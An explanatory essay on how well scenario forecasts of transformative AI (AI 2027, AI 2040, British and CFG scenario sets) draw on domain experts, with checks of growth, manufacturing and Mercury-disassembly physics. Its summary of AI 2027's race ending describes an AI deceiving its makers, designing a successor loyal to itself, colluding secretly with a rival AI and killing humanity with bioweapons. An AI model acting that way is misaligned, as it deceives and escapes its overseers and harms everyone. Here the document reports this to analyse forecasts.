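# Domain expertise in scenario forecasts of transformative AI

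## What these scenarios claim and which fields the claims belong to

A scenario forecast of transformative AI is a dated, causally connected account of how artificial intelligence might change or end human civilisation, offered as a prediction. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025, mostly month by month, and splits into two endings in October 2027. Humans keep control in the "slowdown" ending. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, kills nearly everyone in 2030 and then spreads machinery through the solar system.

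These scenarios progress from office software to satellites around the Sun, which requires claims about machine learning, economic growth, manufacturing, weapons, disease and the movement of trillions of tons of rock. Nobody is a specialist in all of these. How believable such a scenario is depends partly on who could check each claim, and that depends on exactly what the claim is.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

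Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would probably suffice. AI might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some writers set a lower bar, using the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal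 combustion engine. AI 2027 fits the stricter definition, which requires an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a system can do, not its effect on society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A narrow system that upended surveillance could be transformative without being generally intelligent. Even a superintelligence would not be transformative until someone put it to use.

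For this reason, Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capability first exists from the date when people deploy it widely and the date when society measurably changes. AI researchers usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The gap can be wide even within one group. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months). In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and is already transforming the economy by mid-2028, and that short gap is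 a separate, substantial claim that belongs to economics.

### Predicting, exploring and recommending

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question a user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. They count predictions as scenarios, though they note that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would not have. All three kinds now exist for advanced AI, and readers easily mistake one for another.

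AI 2027 tries to predict what will happen. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues write. Exploratory scenarios are contrasting futures that planners use to test their plans, without claiming that any of them is likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), prepared for British officials, has five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and treats their likelihood as outside its scope. The think tank CFG built a similar set by combining nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and discarding the combinations its staff found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. A prescriptive scenario describes what would follow if governments adopted a recommended policy. In one example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it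 "a recommendation, not a prediction".

AI progress has been fast. That would be a fair objection to a scenario forecast, but not to "Slow Burn", because nobody predicted that "Slow Burn" would happen.

A probability forecast attaches a number to a defined event by a stated date, and observers can score it later. The AI Futures Project publishes these too. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A scenario forecast, by contrast, describes a single path, and its dates need not be its authors' central estimates. When AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought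 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. One author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the first milestone in the chain described below.

### The chain of claims in the race ending

The race ending makes five main claims: AI automates AI research, AI capabilities then rise very fast, robots and factories multiply, humans lose control, and industry spreads across the Earth and into space.

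*AI automates AI research.* By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human programmer, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The company runs 200,000 copies, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because research also takes judgement and computing power for experiments. By September a successor that is better at AI research than any human has made it fifty times as fast, or about a year of progress every week.

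Machine learning researchers are the natural judges of this claim, and they would want measurements, some of which exist. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. According to the Government Office for Science scenarios, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 at a success rate of around 50%, which works out at a doubling roughly every three months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this measure has "huge weaknesses" for forecasting, since it is unclear what task length, if any, would mark the full automation of coding. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up working programmers. METR has since estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the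 acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, so the evidence on this claim favours the scenario so far.

*Ability rises quickly.* Superintelligence arrives only nine months after the superhuman coder, through an intelligence explosion in which AI does the research that improves AI. To date each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long humans alone would need for it and then shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. The crux is how much remains to be discovered, because a large speed-up determines only how soon research reaches its limits. In their example, the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halves every year under human research, and AI makes the research a hundred times faster, so the halving takes 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings are possible before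 researchers hit hard limits, the burst ends in 18 to 37 days.

Machine learning researchers could supply evidence on how much experiments depend on scarce computing power, and economists who study innovation could say how quickly the returns to research effort usually fall. The authors think the climb they place in 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

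*Robots and factories multiply.* During 2028 the AIs direct a conversion of industry like that of the Second World War. Existing factories make robots, the robots build better factories, and by the end of the year production reaches a million robots a month. The authors estimate that this economy would double in size in about a year if it stood alone, and faster if it traded with the human economy. They estimate that today's economy doubles about every twenty years. Over a decade, output would grow by a factor of 1.4 if it doubled every twenty years and by a factor of 1,024 if it doubled every year.

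One of their reference points is the car factory, which they estimate produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. A manufacturing engineer would ask about the rest of the supply chain, because a car factory does not produce other car factories or the chips, bearings and machine tools inside them. The relevant evidence would be a parts list for the robots, the time needed to build and commission each kind of plant, and the slowest item on the list. Energy specialists would ask how fast power stations and grids could grow at the same time. Economists would look at the fastest industrial expansions on record and what limited them.

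*Humans lose control.* In October 2027 an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI suspected of deceiving its makers. That AI designs its successor to serve it instead of them, and officials come to depend on the successor's advice. The authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to help each other at humanity's expense. Under an open treaty in 2029 the two governments replace both AIs with a single successor, which inherits their misaligned goals. In mid-2030 that successor releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly to almost everyone and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

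This claim raises at least three separate questions. Machine learning researchers would need to judge whether training would produce an AI with hidden goals, and they would want experiments in which models deceive their trainers under realistic conditions. Political scientists and military scholars would need to judge whether governments and armed forces would hand over so much, using evidence that includes command procedures, wargames and the record of how armies have adopted new weapons. Epidemiologists, virologists and toxicologists would need to judge whether the attack would work. They would ask how an agent could infect nearly everyone without causing noticeable illness, how the trigger would reach people indoors or in remote places, and which populations an infection would be likely to miss, based on past epidemics.

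*Industry spreads over the Earth and into space.* By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean, and it then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material to form rings of satellites around the Sun. Planetary scientists could say where suitable material lies and in what form. Spaceflight engineers would start with an energy budget. Lifting one kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules even with a perfect launcher, so lifting a trillion tonnes from Earth would take some 6 × 10²² joules, very roughly a century of humanity's present energy use. That doesn't rule out the claim, because an economy that doubled every year would be more than a hundred times larger after seven years. But even if the spaceflight engineering is right, the claim about space can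 be no sounder than the claim about factories, which it depends on.

### Multiplying the links

Each claim in the chain presupposes earlier ones, so the probability of the whole is the product of the conditional probabilities:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

If each of the five links is 80% likely given those before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, the chain's probability is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%. The 80% is an illustration, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do not assign one number to every link.

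Because the probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. If an engineer persuaded everyone that the claim about factories had a probability of 40% instead of 80%, the total would fall from 33% to 16%, just as it would if a machine learning researcher had halved the probability of the claim about automated research. Certainty that AI will automate AI research would raise the total only to 41%. A scenario's claims about AI can therefore be well supported while the scenario remains improbable because of its claims about manufacturing or epidemiology.

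The probability of each step has to be estimated given the steps before it. An engineer asked whether anyone will launch trillions of tons into orbit by 2035 will presumably say no. But the relevant question is whether it would happen if superintelligent AI already directed a vast robot workforce, which is much harder to answer from experience. Multiplying specialists' unconditional estimates would make the scenario look far less likely than its own logic implies.

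The 33% figure is the probability of this particular route to catastrophe, not of catastrophe in general. Each added detail lowers that probability, even as it makes the story more vivid. An AI might take control without a robot boom or kill people by some other means, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they explored many other branches. In the race ending, the satellites come five years after the extinction. If planetary scientists showed that the satellites were impossible, the forecast would lose its last paragraph, but its account of the extinction would be unaffected.

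### Three meanings of "expert"

People who argue about these scenarios often appeal to experts, but "expert" has at least three meanings. It can mean someone who knows how AI systems work. It can also mean someone who is good at forecasting, such as a superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. Or it can mean a domain specialist, someone with research or working experience in the field a claim belongs to, such as virology or launch vehicles. The AI expert and the domain specialist are the same person for claims about automated research, but rarely for claims about later developments in the scenarios.

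People who disagree about whether Kokotajlo and colleagues are experts often have different fields in mind. A critic of AI 2027 may mean that they lack expertise in pathogens, while a defender who replies that Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme is talking about AI and forecasting. Both can be right. Statements about review are ambiguous in the same way. AI 2027 received feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. This is good evidence that the early part of the chain was scrutinised, but it doesn't show whether an epidemiologist reviewed the attack or an engineer reviewed the factories.

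None of the three kinds of expertise is sufficient alone. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no track record of predicting AGI, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Domain specialists know their field's current limits but may have no view on what a much more capable engineer could do about them. In 2016, Karnofsky worried about people's intuitions on fields they do not know well, and expected them to err in both directions. Outsiders may miss obstacles that people in the field face every day. They may also think a problem is hard when another discipline already has the tools for it.

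## How the main scenarios were made and who was consulted

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race ending. They later added the slowdown ending, which starts from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. The slowdown ending went through several versions. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a more engaging style.

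Writing in chronological order suits a forecast whose steps depend on one another, because the authors had to decide what the world looked like in one period before asking what would happen in the next. The race ending deserves slightly more trust as a prediction than the slowdown ending, because the authors reached it by following the story, whereas they knew roughly where they wanted the slowdown ending to go before they wrote it.

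Five research supplements accompany the story. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, lists them with their authors: Romeo Dean on computing power and on security, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on timelines, Kokotajlo and Lifland on how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, and Kokotajlo on the goals AI systems might have. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, the speed of improvement and AI company revenue. The supplements cover the early steps of the story, and none is devoted to robots, disease or space.

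Before publication, the group invited anyone interested to review the draft, and warned on the AI Futures Project website that "any such specific forecast will inevitably be inaccurate". It gives different totals for the consultation. On the scenario's front page, it reports about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, while on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page it reports more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. The group also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. An engineer could claim these as easily as an AI researcher could, but only if an engineer with the relevant expertise happened to read the scenario.

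### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a role-played simulation in which participants act as governments, companies or AI systems. The AI Futures Project's version lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last period in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China invades Taiwan in some runs, and a few have escalated to a world war.

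A role-playing exercise like this is good at finding missing actors and unexplained inaction. An author working alone can easily leave a government idle for six months because the plot doesn't need it to act, but a person playing that government will want to do something. The players' choices also show that the same starting point can lead to quite different outcomes, which readers can't see in a scenario with a single path.

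However, most runs end when someone develops superintelligence. In AI 2027, superintelligence comes before the robot factories, the biological weapons and the launches into space, so a typical run never reaches the claims that an engineer or an epidemiologist would want to check.

Longer runs wouldn't help much with those claims, because physical rates go into an exercise as assumptions. If a facilitator tells the players that robot factories double their output every year, the players can explore how presidents and generals might respond, but they can't test whether factories could grow that fast. Repeating the exercise doesn't solve this either. Averaging over 25 runs cuts the error due to chance to about a fifth, since it falls with the square root of the number of runs, but doesn't reduce the error from an assumption that every run shares.

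### AI 2040: Plan A

The group's next big scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, came out on 9 July 2026 after about a year of work. Thomas Larsen was its lead author, with Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that he contributed some writing, but he and the group decided not to list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

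The scenario is a recommendation, but part of it is a forecast. Although its authors do not expect governments to adopt the deal to delay superintelligence, the AI Futures Project calls the deal's effects "predictions". Alexander describes the premise as an America that makes only good choices while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when doing so helps them. The forecast is therefore conditional on governments doing something they probably won't do. Its claims about economic growth and technology after the deal can be wrong in the same way as those in AI 2027, but nobody will be able to score them unless governments adopt the plan.

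The AI Futures Project consulted experts at the leading American AI companies, people who make or shape AI policy, and national security specialists. It also drew on tabletop exercises and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. These sources fit the plan's main problems, which are how two rival governments could reach a deal and how each could tell whether the other was cheating. They are less obviously suited to the decade of industrial growth that follows.

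The supplements cover more ground than those for AI 2027. The menu has 17 entries, including plans for verification, security and detecting secret AI projects. Three are under "Economics": an account of the plan's economic effects, one on computing power and an interactive growth model. The Space Governance Plan is under "Speculative Analysis", with supplements on using AI to aid public reasoning and on aligning advanced AI.

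It is a little surprising that the economics isn't filed there as well, because the growth forecasts are contested and the supplements' headings don't convey how much. Larsen writes that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3% a year to continue for the foreseeable future, whereas he expects explosive growth driven by superhuman AI. Partly because of this divide, he says, very little economic research takes AGI seriously, and the group has "large uncertainty" about many aspects of the economy before, during and after an intelligence explosion.

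The space material seems to be mostly about ownership. According to Alexander, the authors moved it out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it strange to read about which type of auction would allocate galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reader's objection to the scenario's epilogue and the supplement behind it, is also about "permanent property rights over cosmic resources". Economists, lawyers and philosophers can judge how such rights should work, but a planetary scientist is needed to judge whether anyone could collect the resources.

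In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) writes that the authors are especially uncertain about how American government should change, partly because the subject is "further outside our domains of expertise". He invites others to improve on their proposals.

### Scenario scrutiny

The authors chose to present a policy as a story because of a method they call scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method as taking a proposal, trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and seeing where that proves difficult. For example, anyone writing a scenario for a proposal to retrain workers whose jobs AI has automated has to decide which jobs the workers move into, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long they last once automated researchers start working on robotics.

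A useful test at each step is whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing. An author who has two rival countries sign a treaty must explain why neither is trying to get out of it. The group values tabletop exercises partly because players who pursue their roles' goals tend to produce scenarios that pass this test. One reader objected that real leaders are often driven by ego or whim, so a story in equilibrium may be less realistic. That is a fair criticism of the test as a forecasting tool, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether a policy still works when people try to defeat it.

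The authors' best evidence for the method comes from their own drafting. They wanted the story to have the United States and China agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their view of which policies were most urgent.

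Writing the story revealed that a technology was missing, but not how long engineers would need to build it. Alexander says one or two years, but specialists in secure hardware would have to judge that figure. Writing a story can't settle some numbers within AI research either. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. He says most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software is improving, and better measurement would reduce it, but a more detailed story would not.

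The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks to writing scenarios. A scenario doesn't show which parts are confident and which are guesses, since it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Writing concretely can make authors more confident even though they are still confused about whatever they glossed over. People also tend to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and this bias is a particular danger for someone who has spent a year on a scenario.

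The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A good blueprint doesn't prove that the firm deserves the contract, but a client can reasonably refuse to consider a bid without one. The comparison also supports consulting outside specialists, because the bid in the group's version includes calculations of structural integrity, which a client would normally ask an engineer to check. The equivalents in AI 2027 are figures such as the output of a robot factory and the energy needed to reach orbit.

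### A paid critic

The AI Futures Project also hired Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had reviewed AI 2027, as a part-time consultant for about a year, mostly to criticise drafts of AI 2040 and suggest improvements. The group adopted some of his suggestions, then asked him to write up his remaining objections for publication alongside the scenario, and did not review what he wrote. The arrangement is unusual and a good sign of how the group treats disagreement, although Ngo cautioned readers that being paid meant he wasn't fully unbiased.

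Ngo's main complaint is that AI 2040 is part forecast and part recommendation, so readers can't easily tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept, and which they dislike but included for realism. In the scenario, humanity hands control to AI systems in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a science. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, and he could not tell from the text whether the authors would too. He had advised them to remove every date after the deal, because the pace after that point would depend on research results and votes that nobody can foresee.

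He also thinks the scenario overstates the race between the United States and China. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence, and frightened leaders to become cautious for domestic reasons. Larsen lists a similar plan, which starts with domestic regulation, among the alternatives he would like someone to develop into a full scenario. He also lists a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that AI 2040 piles up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that companies could quickly turn to a dangerous purpose if the regulations collapsed.

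Ngo's remaining objection is that the authors accept a sharp takeoff too readily. He argued in July 2026 that AI had so far changed the world much less than people would have expected from its test scores, and that a forecast of sudden change should explain why that gap will close. Kokotajlo denied that the group had been uncritical. He pointed to his forecasting record and said that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one.

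Ngo's objections are substantial, and they concern presentation, politics and the pace of AI progress. Ngo did not examine the scenario's robots or its use of space. A thorough critic from the same field as the authors will mostly find the problems that people in that field know how to look for.

### The British and European scenario sets

Two institutions instead listed what they were unsure about, then built contrasting futures from combinations of possible outcomes. The British government's first set, published in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2023), began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that seemed both important and hard to predict. Each was given two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found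 most diverse and informative. Over 70 experts took part in all. The report also includes research that the office commissioned on how the public saw the results.

For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and experts from government, academia and industry. The team rewrote the evidence and the narratives, then tested them in workshops and through peer review. The reviewers prompted the team to separate job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different matter from what it does to their jobs. That made six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on all six. "Take-Off", for example, has 5 for labour displacement and 1 for both security and cooperation. The five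 published scenarios are a small, deliberately varied selection from the 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of scores.

These scenarios make far fewer physical claims than AI 2027 does. They end in 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040, and even in "Take-Off" the automation of physical work lags behind that of office work. The office also admits that energy, computing power and infrastructure may be a significant constraint in many futures.

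The Department of Health and Social Care later took three of the scenarios, treated advanced AI as given, and asked clinicians, regulators, academics and others in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and complete. Staff sorted the anonymised answers by theme and revised the scenarios accordingly. The clinicians were well placed to judge what a given level of AI would mean for a health service, and they did not have to predict AI progress.

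The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 factors and removed those that mainly caused or resulted from others, leaving the nine yes-or-no factors mentioned in the previous section. These gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many to assess one at a time, so CFG's staff looked for pairs and triplets that did not fit together. For example, they ruled out an American–Chinese arms race without automated AI research. That rule alone eliminates a quarter of the combinations, because it excludes one of the four possible settings of two factors. Some exclusions had nothing to do with plausibility. CFG left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". The share of its scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome.

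The finished report, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), also reflects two rounds of outside advice. CFG recruited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct industry ties to avoid commercial influence. The experts received a draft in September 2024 and joined feedback sessions that November, and others sent comments until April 2025. CFG borrowed elements of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert judgements over several rounds. It also matched questions to people's specialities, asking biosecurity experts about AI-designed weapons and regional specialists about progress in China.

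In its first draft, CFG assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings. The method still contained an inconsistency after reviewers commented on the scenarios. CFG's list of factors defines a narrow American lead as less than one year, but a later passage describes it as at least one year.

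### The fields of the authors and advisers

The table shows the fields each project discloses. For the two AI Futures Project scenarios, the authors' fields come from the biographies on the scenario's website and on the project's current staff page.

| Scenario | Authors or project team | Advisers and reviewers | Engineers, physical scientists or planetary scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | AI governance, forecasting, AI safety, AI policy, computer hardware, blogging | Dozens in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work; about 80 names without fields | Computer hardware among the authors; no fields given for the named reviewers |
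| AI 2040: Plan A | AI governance, forecasting, AI safety, AI policy, computer hardware, mathematics | AI company experts, policymakers, national security experts, AI policy leaders | Computer hardware among the authors; no mention of others in the introduction's account of its advice |
| AI Scenarios 2030 (UK) | Officials from three government bodies; no fields given | Experts from government, academia and industry; no fields given in the account of the method | No information in the account of the method |
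| CFG's five scenarios | AI research and foresight, for the two authors whose roles CFG gives | AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, US national security, biotechnology risks; 18 names, mostly with affiliations | No mention; affiliations mostly with policy institutes and AI research groups |

No project identifies a manufacturing engineer, an energy engineer or a planetary scientist among its authors or advisers in these accounts, though some may have been consulted without being named. The AI Futures Project thanks some well-known people, including the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher William MacAskill, but its list gives no occupations and omits anyone who did not agree to be named. An aerospace engineer could have been among the hundreds of readers. The closest link to spaceflight on the group's current staff page is its managing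 director's past internship at NASA, and her job covers communications, hiring and tabletop exercises.

A longer list of reviewers would help only if the people on it could recognise the errors that matter. If a draft contains a mistake and each of 100 reviewers independently has a 5% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the mistake concerns the supply of industrial bearings, and only two of the 100 know enough to notice it, each with a 50% chance, both will miss it a quarter of the time. If nobody knows enough, the mistake will survive, and the authors will receive no comments about it, just as if the draft had been correct.

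General readers do find some errors. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for AI 2040 pointed out that a footnote had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. Taken literally, that is a factor of one followed by 200 zeros, yet the same footnote had average wealth rising only about 200-fold. Anyone who knows what an order of magnitude is could see the contradiction, but judging whether even a 200-fold rise is possible requires knowing how fast people can build mines, power stations and factories.

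The projects also share many of the same people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Zershaaneh Qureshi advised CFG. Qureshi also reviewed AI 2027, as did Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the CFG scenarios. Greenblatt reviewed AI 2027 before he co-wrote AI 2040. CFG also used AI 2027's analysis of computing power as a ceiling for its own estimates. These exchanges probably improved each project's account of AI. But when AI 2027 and the CFG scenarios agree about how fast computing power could grow, that agreement is weaker evidence than if the two groups had worked separately.

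## Planetary science checks: the claim that Mercury could be taken apart

In AI 2027, machines have built rings of satellites by 2035 that would be an early part of a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The best-known plan for a complete swarm is to take Mercury apart. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has cited that plan in an online forum as evidence that a swarm could be built within years. The plan includes specific claims about mass, energy and time, so anyone who knows some physics can check much of it. Several people have done so, but none with a known background is a planetary scientist.

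### Exploratory engineering

It is often possible to work out from known physics whether a technology that nobody can yet build could work, and how. This is called exploratory engineering. The design can be crude, because it only has to work on paper to show that the technology is possible.

Two well-known successes appear in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued from an equation for rocket motion that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel:

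Δv = v ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, v is the exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's masses at launch and once the fuel is gone. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s, ignoring air resistance and the fuel spent fighting gravity. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s, roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen provide, the rocket must weigh 12 times as much full as empty. At 1 km/s, roughly what gunpowder provides, the ratio is about 73,000, which is unworkable. Tsiolkovsky knew which kind of fuel to use, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

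The writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out that three satellites above the equator, each orbiting once a day and so staying over a fixed spot, could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He published the idea about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched.

These examples are famous because they came true. Epoch AI admits that it selected them to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were visible. Two successes are compatible with a success rate of one in two or one in two hundred. Some failed ideas don't count against the method, because its calculations exposed the flaw. In MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview by an AI safety institute, Sandberg explains that most calculations in the literature count against the Bussard ramjet, a classic idea for a starship that would scoop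 up interstellar gas for fuel. Forecasters should worry about designs that work on paper but fail because of something nobody included in the calculation.

### "Eternity in six hours"

The plan to take Mercury apart comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no aliens if intelligent life is likely. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could launch probes at every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output, which makes the absence of visitors more puzzling. Capturing that output would require a Dyson swarm, and they chose Mercury as the source of material for it.

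Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-reproduction, and that machines can take over any task. They expect both AI and self-reproducing machines to be plausible "over the next few millennia". People usually cite the paper for its 31-year figure, but the 31 years begin only once that technology exists. AI 2027 has superintelligence invent the technology within a few years. Anyone who cites the paper to support a date in the 2030s therefore adds a forecast that Armstrong and Sandberg did not make.

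The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power drives launchers that throw material off the planet. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing rock, or is lost. Half the material is suitable for collectors. Turning it into collectors and moving them to the right orbit takes five years, after which they beam power back to Mercury for more mining.

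The first round is easy to reproduce. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,160 watts per square metre, so the first array yields about 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes to the launchers. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the launchers can send up 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that tonnage makes about 680 square kilometres of collectors, which average 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Six rounds of 680-fold growth would take thirty years and produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun.

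Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that taking Mercury apart completely would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. A separate design, in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), takes roughly fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little because exponential growth finishes the job within a few cycles. Their argument holds for the panels' efficiency, since a low value adds a few years, but not for an obstacle that grows along with the power.

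### Waste heat

Some of the power sent to Mercury would leave again with the launched material, and some would end up stored in chemical bonds. The rest would become heat, which a planet in a vacuum can lose only by radiating it. A pseudonymous blogger, thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, worked out how hot the surface would have to get. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, an ideal radiator with surface area A and temperature T gives off a power of

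P = σAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and Mercury's surface is 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres. If all of that output reached Mercury and became heat, the temperature would be

T = (P / σA)^¼ ≈ 97,500 K

The surface of the Sun is about 5,800 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide melts at around 4,000 K, which is about the highest melting point of any material. The iron and silicates that make up Mercury melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K.

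The Sun's whole output is an extreme case, because in the paper Mercury is completely dismantled before the last collectors are in place. The power available still reaches about 10²⁴ watts towards the end of the dismantling. If nine-tenths of that became heat, Mercury's surface would reach about 21,500 K, and the launchers would have melted years earlier.

It is more useful to ask how fast the work could go if the surface had to stay below some chosen temperature. Suppose a fraction f of the incoming power P becomes heat and the remainder lifts material. The planet has to radiate the heat, so fP = σAT⁴, and that fixes the largest P the surface can stand. Mercury's gravitational binding energy E, the energy needed to pull all its matter apart, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Dividing it by the lifting power, (1 − f)P, gives the time:

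t = E f / ((1 − f) σ A T⁴)

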